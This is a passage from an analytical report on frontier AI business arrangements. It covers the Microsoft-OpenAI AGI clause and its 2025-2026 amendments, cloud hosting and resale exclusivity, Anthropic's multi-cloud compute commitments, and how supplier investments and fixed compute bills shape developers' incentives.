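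If revenue grew by half each year, to $30 billion and then $45 billion, declaring AGI at the start rather than the end of the three years would save $19 billion.

Microsoft would lose somewhat less than OpenAI gained, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. About $1.1 billion of the $4 billion it stopped receiving would in effect come back to it as a shareholder, leaving a loss of about $2.9 billion a year. OpenAI might also gain less than $4 billion, if Microsoft's payments to OpenAI stopped at the same time. If Azure's sales of OpenAI's models were $5 billion a year, those payments would be $1 billion, and OpenAI's net saving would fall to $3 billion.

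On these figures, declaring AGI would still save OpenAI billions of dollars a year. Reuters also noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a saving that large would make its finances look much better.

### How the choice of test changes the incentives

When the developer's own board decides, the developer gains by declaring AGI as soon as it plausibly can. Under the original contract, a declaration would also have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's new technology, which could have been worth far more than the revenue share. OpenAI probably held back mainly because it depended on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had a reason to care who sat on OpenAI's board, since the board had the power to declare AGI. GeekWire's court files include messages from November 2023 in which Nadella and his colleagues vetted candidates for the new board at Altman's request, though the messages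 do not concern AGI. Nadella later testified that he had objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored him.

A profit test makes it harder to declare AGI early, but it measures commercial success, which can be very different from what makes a system dangerous. A model that could automate most AI research might not count if OpenAI used it only internally and nobody could say what it would earn, while a much less capable model might count if enough people paid for it. The test also gives both companies a reason to dispute profit forecasts, with OpenAI arguing for higher figures and Microsoft for lower ones. A developer that wants to escape the licence also has an incentive to make as much money as possible, as quickly as possible.

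An independent panel can stop a developer from declaring AGI too early, but it may not help if the developer would rather not declare it at all. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the panel would verify a declaration by OpenAI. It did not say whether the panel could start its own inquiry or who would choose its members. OpenAI had some reason not to declare AGI, because the compute thresholds applied only until somebody did. A declaration might have freed Microsoft to use OpenAI's technology in training runs of any size. Microsoft would have lost money, exclusivity and access to research IP after a declaration, but it could have gained more freedom to use the models it already had.

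Since April 2026, OpenAI has owed Microsoft the same share of its revenue until a fixed date, whether or not it has built AGI. This mostly removes the financial incentive for OpenAI to declare AGI or for Microsoft to deny it. The payments are also capped, at $38 billion according to a report in The Information cited by GeekWire. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, which would take a little over three years at $60 billion a year.

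Expiry dates give a developer a reason to delay signing a large contract until the revenue share ends, or to hold back a model until the licence ends. If the October terms on research IP still apply, Microsoft's rights to internal models end two years before its rights to released ones. In 2031 and 2032, OpenAI could keep a model from Microsoft by not releasing it, and its most capable systems might be used inside the company for longer while the public knew little about them. That would be bad, although the revenue OpenAI would lose by holding a model back gives it a reason not to.

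Other industries have preferred triggers that are easy to observe. Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money when a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After vague early contracts led to long disputes, the bond market moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date. AGI has no comparable measure. The developer could train its models for whatever test the contract named, and the choice of test would be worth billions to one side or the other.

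OpenAI's other contracts may still refer to AGI. Reuters cites a report in The Information that a large part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, declaring that it had achieved AGI would bring OpenAI new money. Altman has said that OpenAI no longer signs deals that end when it reaches AGI, because he expects that to happen soon.

### The clause as a safety measure

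OpenAI presented the limit on Microsoft's licence as a way to protect its mission. In 2019, co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". It would license some of its work to pay for building AGI, but would refuse if licensing went against the mission. Altman gave a related reason for founding OpenAI when he testified in 2026 that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

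The argument for the clause is that a company that has invested billions in AGI will want to sell it quickly, even if it is dangerous. If the investor's licence ends at AGI, the decision about whether to release it stays with a nonprofit board that has no duty to maximise profit. The board can then delay or refuse a release without breaking a contract, which is a real advantage.

The clause loses much of its value if nobody can tell when it applies. Reuters points out that it is hard to measure whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work without first using it in the real economy. Laws or ethical concerns might slow that use even when the system is capable enough. So a board that wanted to withhold a dangerous system might have had to release it first to prove that the clause applied.

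The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI, Satya Nadella and Sam Altman, did not agree on what would count as AGI. Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested looking for economic growth of 10% a year. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. Later that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had barely noticed, but OpenAI did not invoke the clause on that basis.

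Self-interest makes the problem worse, because a declaration of AGI made on behalf of the mission would also have saved OpenAI billions. Microsoft or anyone else could reasonably have suspected the board's motive, and even an honest board would have had trouble proving that it was acting out of caution.

Enforcement would also have been slow. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight over what a catastrophe bond covered after a hurricane in 2008. Five years before the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3, so a court case that long could have continued through several generations of AI models. The Musk trial did little to clarify how a court would apply the definition. The Information reports that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late.

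Even if the AGI clause had been enforced promptly, Microsoft could have lost the AGI system but kept the model before it, which might have been only one training run behind. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models up to the day AGI was declared, and it ran many of the computers they were on. The research restriction was meant to stop Microsoft from using the earlier model to develop AGI itself, so the clause was much stronger while both were in force.

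The clause also did not limit OpenAI. It left AGI with one developer, whose chief executive had returned within days of the board firing him. The clause would therefore have only slightly reassured the people who worry most about commercial pressure on whoever builds AGI.

On balance, the clause was a weak safeguard. Its clearest practical effect was that the threat of declaring AGI seems to have helped OpenAI get Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. The clause could have mattered more if a determined board had used it early and accepted the consequences, but after the events of November 2023, it is hard to believe that a board could have resisted Microsoft and OpenAI's own staff for long.

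### What removing it changes

Microsoft gained the right to post-AGI models in October 2025, six months before commentators said the AGI clause had ended. If OpenAI builds AGI by the end of 2032 and releases it, Microsoft has a licence to it. OpenAI said this right was subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" but did not say what they were, who would set them or whether Microsoft could refuse them. It did not mention them in April 2026. For anyone worried about a commercial partner gaining access to AGI, the October agreement was therefore the larger change.

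The April amendment removed most of the reward for calling a system AGI. That should make OpenAI's and Microsoft's claims about their models' abilities easier to believe, although both companies still have an incentive to impress investors. If the panel no longer exists, people outside the two companies have lost a formal say in whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The panel would have been a limited check, since OpenAI did not say that the panel could block a release.

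OpenAI can still choose not to release a dangerous model, and neither company has announced any duty to tell the public when one of them reaches AGI. Microsoft is also still free to build its own AGI, and because that freedom comes from a separate term, it would keep it even if the licence ended.

The amendment may also spread OpenAI's technology further. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now give other companies comparable rights, and nothing in the announced terms would prevent it from licensing an AGI system to several companies at once.

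## Exclusive rights to host and sell a developer's models

Microsoft's licence gave it OpenAI's technology for its own products. Other terms in the same partnership decided whose computers OpenAI could use and which companies could sell its models. People often call all of these terms "exclusivity", but they involve three separate rights:

- supplying the compute on which a developer trains its models
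- hosting the finished models, which means running them whenever customers use them
- reselling the models to the cloud company's own customers, usually on the same bill as their other cloud services

In 2023, a business could buy access to OpenAI's models from either OpenAI or Microsoft. Only Microsoft hosted the models, so they ran on Azure in both cases.

Training compute limits how capable a developer's next model can be. Hosting and resale affect this less directly, by changing how many customers the developer can reach and therefore how much it can spend on training.

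| From | Compute for training | Hosting for customers | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft only | Microsoft as "preferred partner" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft only | Microsoft only | Microsoft, alongside OpenAI's own sales |
| June 2024 | Microsoft only, for pre-training frontier models | Azure, partly on Oracle's machines | Unchanged |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI may also build its own | API only on Azure | Unchanged |
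| October 2025 | Any supplier | API only on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Microsoft for the API; other clouds may sell other products |
| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, but Azure gets products first | Any cloud |

### How OpenAI outgrew a single supplier

OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider when Microsoft first invested in the company. Three and a half years later, OpenAI (2023) specified that the exclusivity covered all its research, its API and its products. By then, it had trained all of its models on Azure supercomputers.

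This kind of exclusivity stops a developer from buying elsewhere, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to provide as much as the developer wants. Microsoft promised in 2023 to spend more on OpenAI's supercomputers, but the companies announced no minimum. That autumn, Altman asked Nadella for billions more. Nadella was willing at first but reconsidered after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, as Metz, Isaac and Griffith reported in *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (2024). Over the next few months, OpenAI kept asking for more money and computing power, and Microsoft refused.

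Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* quotes New York Times reporting that OpenAI expected its computing costs to grow about sevenfold in five years, from at least $5.4 billion in 2024 to $37.5 billion a year by 2029. OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft was not providing enough computing power. Some said it would be Microsoft's fault if another company reached AGI first, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft could be left behind if it is only using OpenAI technologies*.

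These complaints come from unnamed people on one side of the relationship. OpenAI was short of money as well as machines. It expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, so any supplier that built data centres for it would have been taking a risk.

Microsoft made an exception in June 2024, when Oracle (2024) announced that it would provide additional capacity for OpenAI. Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI* explains that Oracle supplied the computers and Microsoft supplied the software that ran them, so OpenAI was in a sense still using Azure. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle Cloud* reports that OpenAI would use the new machines mainly to run its models and would keep all pre-training of its frontier models on the supercomputers it had built with Microsoft. Later that year, Microsoft agreed to charge OpenAI less for computing under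 a future contract.

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. If Oracle, say, offered OpenAI a data centre at a certain price, OpenAI would have to take the terms to Microsoft, which could match them or let Oracle have the business. OpenAI could now get capacity that Microsoft didn't want to build. Microsoft, which had become worried about depending too much on OpenAI, no longer had to choose between paying for all the capacity OpenAI wanted and holding OpenAI back.

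A right of first refusal can still discourage other suppliers. They may spend months planning a site only for the holder to match their offer, and the deals they win are mostly the ones the holder thought were bad. This may not have affected OpenAI's largest project, because Microsoft separately approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the changes allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, which the partners announced the same day.

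Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, which it said "runs on Azure". Later in 2025, OpenAI said it was using Google's cloud to run ChatGPT and the API, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), which cites CNBC. It isn't clear how both statements could be true. Microsoft may have consented, as it had with Oracle, or it may not have minded whose machines OpenAI rented as long as Google couldn't sell the API to its own customers.

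### What Microsoft got for giving up first refusal

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, in the agreement that also allowed OpenAI to restructure. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. That is almost seven times the computing bill OpenAI had projected a year earlier for 2029. OpenAI did not say over how many years it would spend the money.

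Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on business that it might not have had the capacity to serve, but it gained a firm order for $250 billion. In the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). So Microsoft remained one of OpenAI's largest suppliers even without priority.

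OpenAI could now sign with other suppliers without offering Microsoft the business first. It probably wanted this mainly because it needed compute. But the companies negotiated the change together with the restructuring, Microsoft's stake and the AGI terms, so it is hard to say what OpenAI gave up in return.

The hosting terms changed less. OpenAI's API stayed on Azure, and so did any API product that OpenAI developed with another company. OpenAI could put its other products on any cloud, so a lot of money depended on whether a product counted as an API.

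### The Amazon deal and Microsoft's objection

Amazon and OpenAI tested that boundary on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, a platform on which organisations build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI would also use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. It expanded its $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

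The two companies were also developing what they called a Stateful Runtime Environment, which AWS would offer through Bedrock, its service for using AI models. A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so a customer's software has to resend the earlier messages each time it continues a conversation. A stateful service saves earlier work and can keep files, tools and permissions ready for an agent that works for hours or days.

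On the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure was still the only cloud for stateless APIs, and that any stateless requests from the Amazon partnership would run there. They also said Azure would continue to host Frontier, so on this reading Amazon could sell Frontier while it ran on Microsoft's cloud.

That was hard to reconcile with the Amazon announcement, in which OpenAI said the Trainium capacity would support Frontier as well as the stateful service. There was also a technical problem, because an agent with a memory still has to call a model many times, and each call can look just like a stateless request. If the calls went to Azure, AWS would mostly be running the memory and tools around a model hosted by its competitor. If they stayed on AWS, Microsoft could say that OpenAI had got around the contract by adding a memory. The Free Press Journal called the distinction a loophole.

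Within three weeks, Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). TechSpot quotes an unnamed Microsoft insider from the same report as saying, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it". But Microsoft's case may have been weaker than this quote suggests, because courts mostly enforce a contract's wording, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* describes the complaint as a possible violation of the "spirit, if not the letter" of the agreement.

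OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement too. Quartz reports that its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo in April that the Microsoft partnership had been essential but had limited OpenAI's ability to "meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Amazon's Bedrock. In Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser calls demand through the Amazon partnership "frankly staggering". She has an incentive to promote a new sales channel, but her complaint about reaching customers is plausible, because a business that keeps its data on AWS has to move some of it, or set up a second supplier, to use a model that is only on Azure.

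Microsoft never sued. The Decoder reported that Altman and Nadella negotiated the April amendment themselves over several weeks. The amendment settled the dispute by letting OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud, so it no longer mattered which requests were stateless.

OpenAI still has to launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. Foley paraphrases this as "unable or unwilling", which would free OpenAI more often, because the original wording seems to require both conditions. The companies did not say how long Microsoft's head start lasts, and a few days would be worth very little.

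OpenAI's models and its programming tool, Codex, appeared on Bedrock the day after the amendment, according to 量子位's *死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云*. Google Cloud followed in October with a deal covering GPT-6 Astra and two other models. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, notes that Google now sells a competitor's models next to its own. Fried doesn't list Frontier in the Google deal, so Amazon may still be the only outside cloud that sells it.

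Google also promotes itself as the only large cloud provider that offers all three leading families of closed models. Amazon and Microsoft presumably lack Google's own Gemini. A company that owns both a cloud and a frontier developer can keep the developer's models exclusive to its cloud without a contract.

### Anthropic's use of several clouds

Anthropic has favoured AWS since 2023, but has not given it all of its cloud business. It named AWS its primary cloud provider that September, when Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic. In November 2024, Amazon announced that AWS would also be Anthropic's primary training partner, and that Anthropic would train and run future models on Amazon's chips. Under a later agreement, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, and received an option to buy future generations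 of Amazon's chips.

"Primary" has turned out to be a loose term. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists the minimum amounts it owes its three large cloud partners whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports:

| Cloud partner | Anthropic's minimum commitment | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% |
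| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% |

Anthropic thus owes its primary provider less than it owes Google. It pays suppliers only as they deliver capacity, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic hasn't paid for it in advance but still lacks the compute.

All three companies also sell Claude, so none of them can have an exclusive right to resell it, but a deal can favour a supplier in other ways. The exhibits to the October 2026 prospectus show that Amazon and Google release some of their funding to Anthropic only when it reaches milestones. Rijo reports that Google's milestones depend on revenue and Amazon's on units of capacity. If Anthropic takes those units from AWS, it has a financial reason to keep choosing Amazon's chips even when another supplier's would do. Anthropic blacked out the size of the units, so outsiders can't tell how strong the incentive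 is.

Even less is public about OpenAI's current contracts. The company has also filed to sell shares, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the filing was confidential.

Anthropic's approach has let it add suppliers quickly. In May 2026, Musk announced that Anthropic would use the capacity at SpaceX's largest data centre, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Under the terms OpenAI had in 2023, a developer would have needed its partner's permission for such a deal. This freedom required years of engineering to make Anthropic's software run on several kinds of chip. Anthropic also has less protection if capacity runs short, since each of its large partners has other customers and its own models to serve.

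### Whether exclusivity held OpenAI back

Exclusivity probably got OpenAI more compute in the first years of the deal than it would otherwise have had. According to Nadella, nobody else was willing to fund OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft gave it discounts. A supercomputer designed around one customer is also risky to build if that customer can leave for a cheaper cloud as soon as the machine is finished, so OpenAI's promise to stay gave Microsoft more reason to build one.

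From late 2023, exclusivity seems to have done OpenAI more harm than good. OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft would supply, and it used each new freedom almost immediately. It announced Stargate on the day it gained the right to build its own capacity, and it began selling on Bedrock a day after the April amendment. It is unclear how much faster OpenAI would have moved without the restrictions. Chips were scarce everywhere in 2024, and few suppliers would have built on a large scale for a company losing $5 billion a year, though Oracle was evidently willing to build some. OpenAI also stayed at or near the frontier throughout, so the shortage can't have been crippling.

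Exclusivity probably helped OpenAI early on more than it hurt later, because without Microsoft's computers OpenAI might never have reached the frontier. Exclusivity is most useful to a developer that has little else to offer a cloud company. By October 2025, however, OpenAI could secure a huge supply of computing power from Microsoft by promising to pay for it, without promising to buy only from Microsoft.

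The hosting terms, by contrast, did little to get OpenAI more compute and lost it customers, though how many is uncertain. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. But it is easy to grow quickly from nothing, and Fried noted in October that neither company had published figures for the additional business.

Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models may also have strengthened OpenAI's competitors, because a cloud company that can't sell the most popular models has a strong reason to pay for an alternative. Amazon couldn't offer its customers OpenAI's API. It added Claude to Bedrock in April 2023, and five months later it announced an investment in Anthropic, which became OpenAI's strongest rival. Amazon might have backed Anthropic anyway, as Google did while developing models of its own.

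Exclusivity slowed one developer somewhat after 2023 and probably sped up another. Ending it gives OpenAI more compute and customers, which should let it move faster. It also puts OpenAI and Anthropic in more direct competition, because a customer can now switch between them without changing clouds.

### Developers without a large partner

Getting a model onto a large cloud is relatively easy for a small developer. Bedrock offers more than a hundred models (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*), and Google offers more than 200. A listing is valuable because many large businesses have already committed to spending a set amount with a cloud company, and buying a model through the cloud's marketplace can count towards that amount. Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's head of partnerships, gives these committed budgets as a reason for selling through the clouds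 (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*).

A small developer can reach the same budgets, but it now competes with OpenAI for them on every large cloud. Until April 2026, it had one fewer strong competitor for Amazon's customers. The cloud companies are better placed because they get paid whichever model the customer picks. Mike Leone, an analyst quoted by Fried, expects that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage will go to whichever company best handles customers' data, governance and costs. Cloud companies provide most of those services.

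Finding a sponsor may also be harder. In 2023, Amazon needed a strong model to sell, and Anthropic could provide one. Today Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all sell both GPT and Claude, so they have less need to spend billions on a third independent developer. Having another good model to choose from would help them bargain with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they can get much of that advantage by improving their own models.

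The same two developers can also now order compute from every large cloud company years ahead. At Amazon alone, they have arranged for up to seven gigawatts between them. Firm orders help cloud companies finance new data centres, which could eventually ease the shortage for everyone. Until then, developers that can't commit to spending billions will probably have to take leftover capacity or pay more.

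Better training methods could help a small developer more than any change in the contracts. Magic needed only about $0.5 million of compute to match a leading Chinese base model, which a startup can afford without a cloud partner. But the startup would still need many chips to serve a popular model.

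## Investments repaid as purchases of computing power

No cloud company has had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models since April 2026, and none has ever had exclusive rights to Anthropic's. Cloud and chip companies now tie themselves to developers mainly through deals in which they buy shares in a developer and the developer commits to buying computing power from them.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which commits to buying $10 billion of compute from it each year for eight years. After one year, the cloud company has received its $10 billion back as revenue and still owns the shares. If that year's compute costs $6 billion to supply, the company has in effect paid $6 billion for shares worth $10 billion. It gets this discount only if its machines would otherwise have sat idle. When chips are scarce, it could have sold the same compute to another customer for $10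 billion, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

The developer has received a year's compute and must still pay for seven more years from sales or new investors' money. Forlini calls such relationships circular, and a common worry is that suppliers are paying for their own sales. How much this matters depends on what share of the bill the supplier's money covers.

### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

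OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure is about 19 times the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft invested in the company.

Quartz puts Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion and OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion. These figures are inconsistent, because 27% of $850 billion is about $230 billion. The $135 billion figure matches a valuation of $500 billion, so it is probably out of date. Later investment has presumably also reduced Microsoft's percentage.

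Estimates of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI vary even more. In recorded testimony played to the jury in the Musk trial, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected about $9.5 billion in total through the relationship. Yet OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026 alone. The recording may have been old, or Wetter may have left out some of OpenAI's cloud spending.

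Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays an outside estimate of OpenAI's share, based on an analysis of Microsoft's filings from that summer. If the 70% share held in the following quarter, Microsoft's AI revenue would have been about $14 billion, with only about $4 billion coming from all its other AI customers. Microsoft therefore has a strong financial interest in OpenAI's growth, even while it builds competing models.

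### The suppliers that invest in Anthropic

Anthropic has arrangements of this kind with several suppliers. The investments and purchases appear to be linked, because Google signed both its investment agreement and its cloud contract with Anthropic in March 2026, and Amazon signed both of its agreements in April.

| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | Further money available | Anthropic's purchases |
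|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion in 2023–2025, about $5 billion in April 2026 | Up to $15 billion as capacity arrives, and an option to invest up to $5 billion | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google | Earlier investments, about $10 billion in March 2026, about $10 billion at the listing | Up to $20 billion, less up to $10 billion for the shares bought at the listing | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
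| Microsoft | $5 billion promised in late 2025, more at the listing | None disclosed | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 |
| Nvidia | $10 billion promised in late 2025, more at the listing | None disclosed | Mostly indirect, through companies that own its chips |
| SpaceX | None known | None known | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029, with early exit |

Press reports of Amazon's investment match the filings fairly well. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon could invest up to $20 billion more. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the prospectus lists $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion. The remaining $5 billion is probably an option that Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

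The size of Google's investment is less clear. Nolan reported a commitment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion contingent on milestones. But the prospectus lists further financing of up to $20 billion, available until December 2030, and Cape Fear Advisors found the same amount in the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent. Rijo, who reviewed the exhibits, still writes that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing, which may explain the difference between the $30 billion and $20 billion figures.

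Google planned to use that option in full, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Doing so reduces the milestone financing by up to $10 billion, leaving perhaps half of it. Anthropic received the money from the share sale without first having to reach a revenue target.

Broadcom's notes are the clearest example of money returning to the investor, because they can be used only to pay rent owed to Broadcom. They normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting in cash. This lets Anthropic keep more cash now but increases what it owes later. A $1 billion note left for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

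Google also supports its chip sales by guaranteeing other companies' rent. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Landlords are more willing to build for a young company if Google has promised to pay the rent should that company fail.

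The worry that Anthropic depends on its suppliers' investments to buy their computing power seems overstated. Amazon's $13 billion investment covers about 12% of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Sean reports that Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered its compute and infrastructure cost of $9.9 billion. Some of that revenue came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic and use Claude in their own work and products, but Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year.

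### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

Under their February 2026 deal, Amazon's full $50 billion investment in OpenAI would cover a larger share of the customer's bill, about 36% of OpenAI's $138 billion of contracts with AWS. Amazon has firmly committed only $15 billion so far.

OpenAI and Amazon announced that the other $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Before the deal was final, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had named a stock market listing or an AGI milestone as possible conditions. Amazon later confirmed in a filing that there was a milestone but blacked out what it was. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Amazon might have to pay within five business days of notice that OpenAI had met the milestone.

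GeekWire's analysis, as summarised in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, also supports the claim that a public offering before 2029 would release the money, and adds that Amazon's obligation would lapse if the cloud partnership ended. To receive the $35 billion, OpenAI would therefore have to remain an AWS customer until it goes public or meets the undisclosed milestone. The milestone may concern AGI, but this is based on anonymous sources and press speculation.

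### Renting from SpaceX

SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic but has no known investment in the company. In May 2026, Anthropic rented more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and then extended the deal to a second site. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's listing documents, cited in Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*.

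Later agreements raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic doesn't have to spend that much. Zinner explains that neither side can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After that, either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, so even if it stayed in both agreements until the end of June 2027, it would owe about $22 billion for those seven months.

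SpaceX can also end the deal, which matters more for the race. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on all its compute and infrastructure. SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, now supplies Anthropic with capacity costing almost as much, and could withdraw it in 2027 with three months' notice. SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so, since Cape Fear Advisors puts the deal's yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. The figure is about 4% for Google and lower for Microsoft and Amazon.

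### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus left the total in its table of commitments blank, so the early totals come from journalists who added up the contracts. The Information published one before the filing, in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and Mowshowitz (2026) reached a much higher one in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports the total Anthropic gave on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total from the next amendment, eight days later.

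| Source | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | $517 billion | Deals over 11 months, before the prospectus |
| Forlini | $542–567 billion | October prospectus, including estimated later purchases of Google chip capacity |
| Kahn | Up to $750 billion | October prospectus, including leases of chips |
| Mowshowitz | Roughly $800 billion | October prospectus |
| Rijo | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total on 2 November |
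| EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's total on 10 November |

The last figure is the best one, but it may be incomplete. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for capacity on Google's TPU chips, delivered between 2028 and 2031. Zinner and Sean both note that the company leaves this estimate out of its table. Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Much of the money is not due for years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

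The commitments also differ in how binding they are. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can end the Microsoft contract on the same grounds, and can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. It counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI, but most of those contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI could cancel.

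Developers sign such long contracts partly because short-term contracts are expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

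### Whether a fixed bill makes a developer release sooner

Suppose a developer owes $150 billion for compute next year. It will earn $195 billion if it releases a new model and $130 billion if it holds the model back for more safety testing. The table compares this case with one where the developer owes less (all figures in billions of dollars).

| | Compute bill of 150 | Compute bill of 100 |
|---|---|---|
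| Left after release | 45 | 95 |
| Left after delay | −20 | 30 |
| Cost of delay | 65 | 65 |

Delay costs $65 billion in both cases, because the developer owes the bill whether or not it releases the model. But a larger commitment makes delay more dangerous. A developer with the larger bill and less than $20 billion in reserve would run out of money if it waited, so its managers might release a model they would otherwise have held back.

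A fixed bill also stops a developer from saving money by returning machines it doesn't need, but this effect is probably small. Serving customers takes only about a fifth of Anthropic's compute spending, which would be $30 billion of a $150 billion bill. If the need for that capacity fell by a third, in line with revenue, a flexible contract would save $10 billion, reducing the cost of delay from $65 billion to $55 billion. The fixed bill also has a small safety advantage, because the developer can use the spare machines for testing at little extra cost.

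The pressure therefore comes mostly from the danger of insolvency, and Anthropic looks fairly safe from that for now. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed for the next year. It has since raised about $118 billion by going public and selling shares to suppliers. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, it would bring in about $288 billion, which is $163 billion less than the $451.6 billion in costs it expects to incur. Its reserves of about $250 billion would cover the difference.

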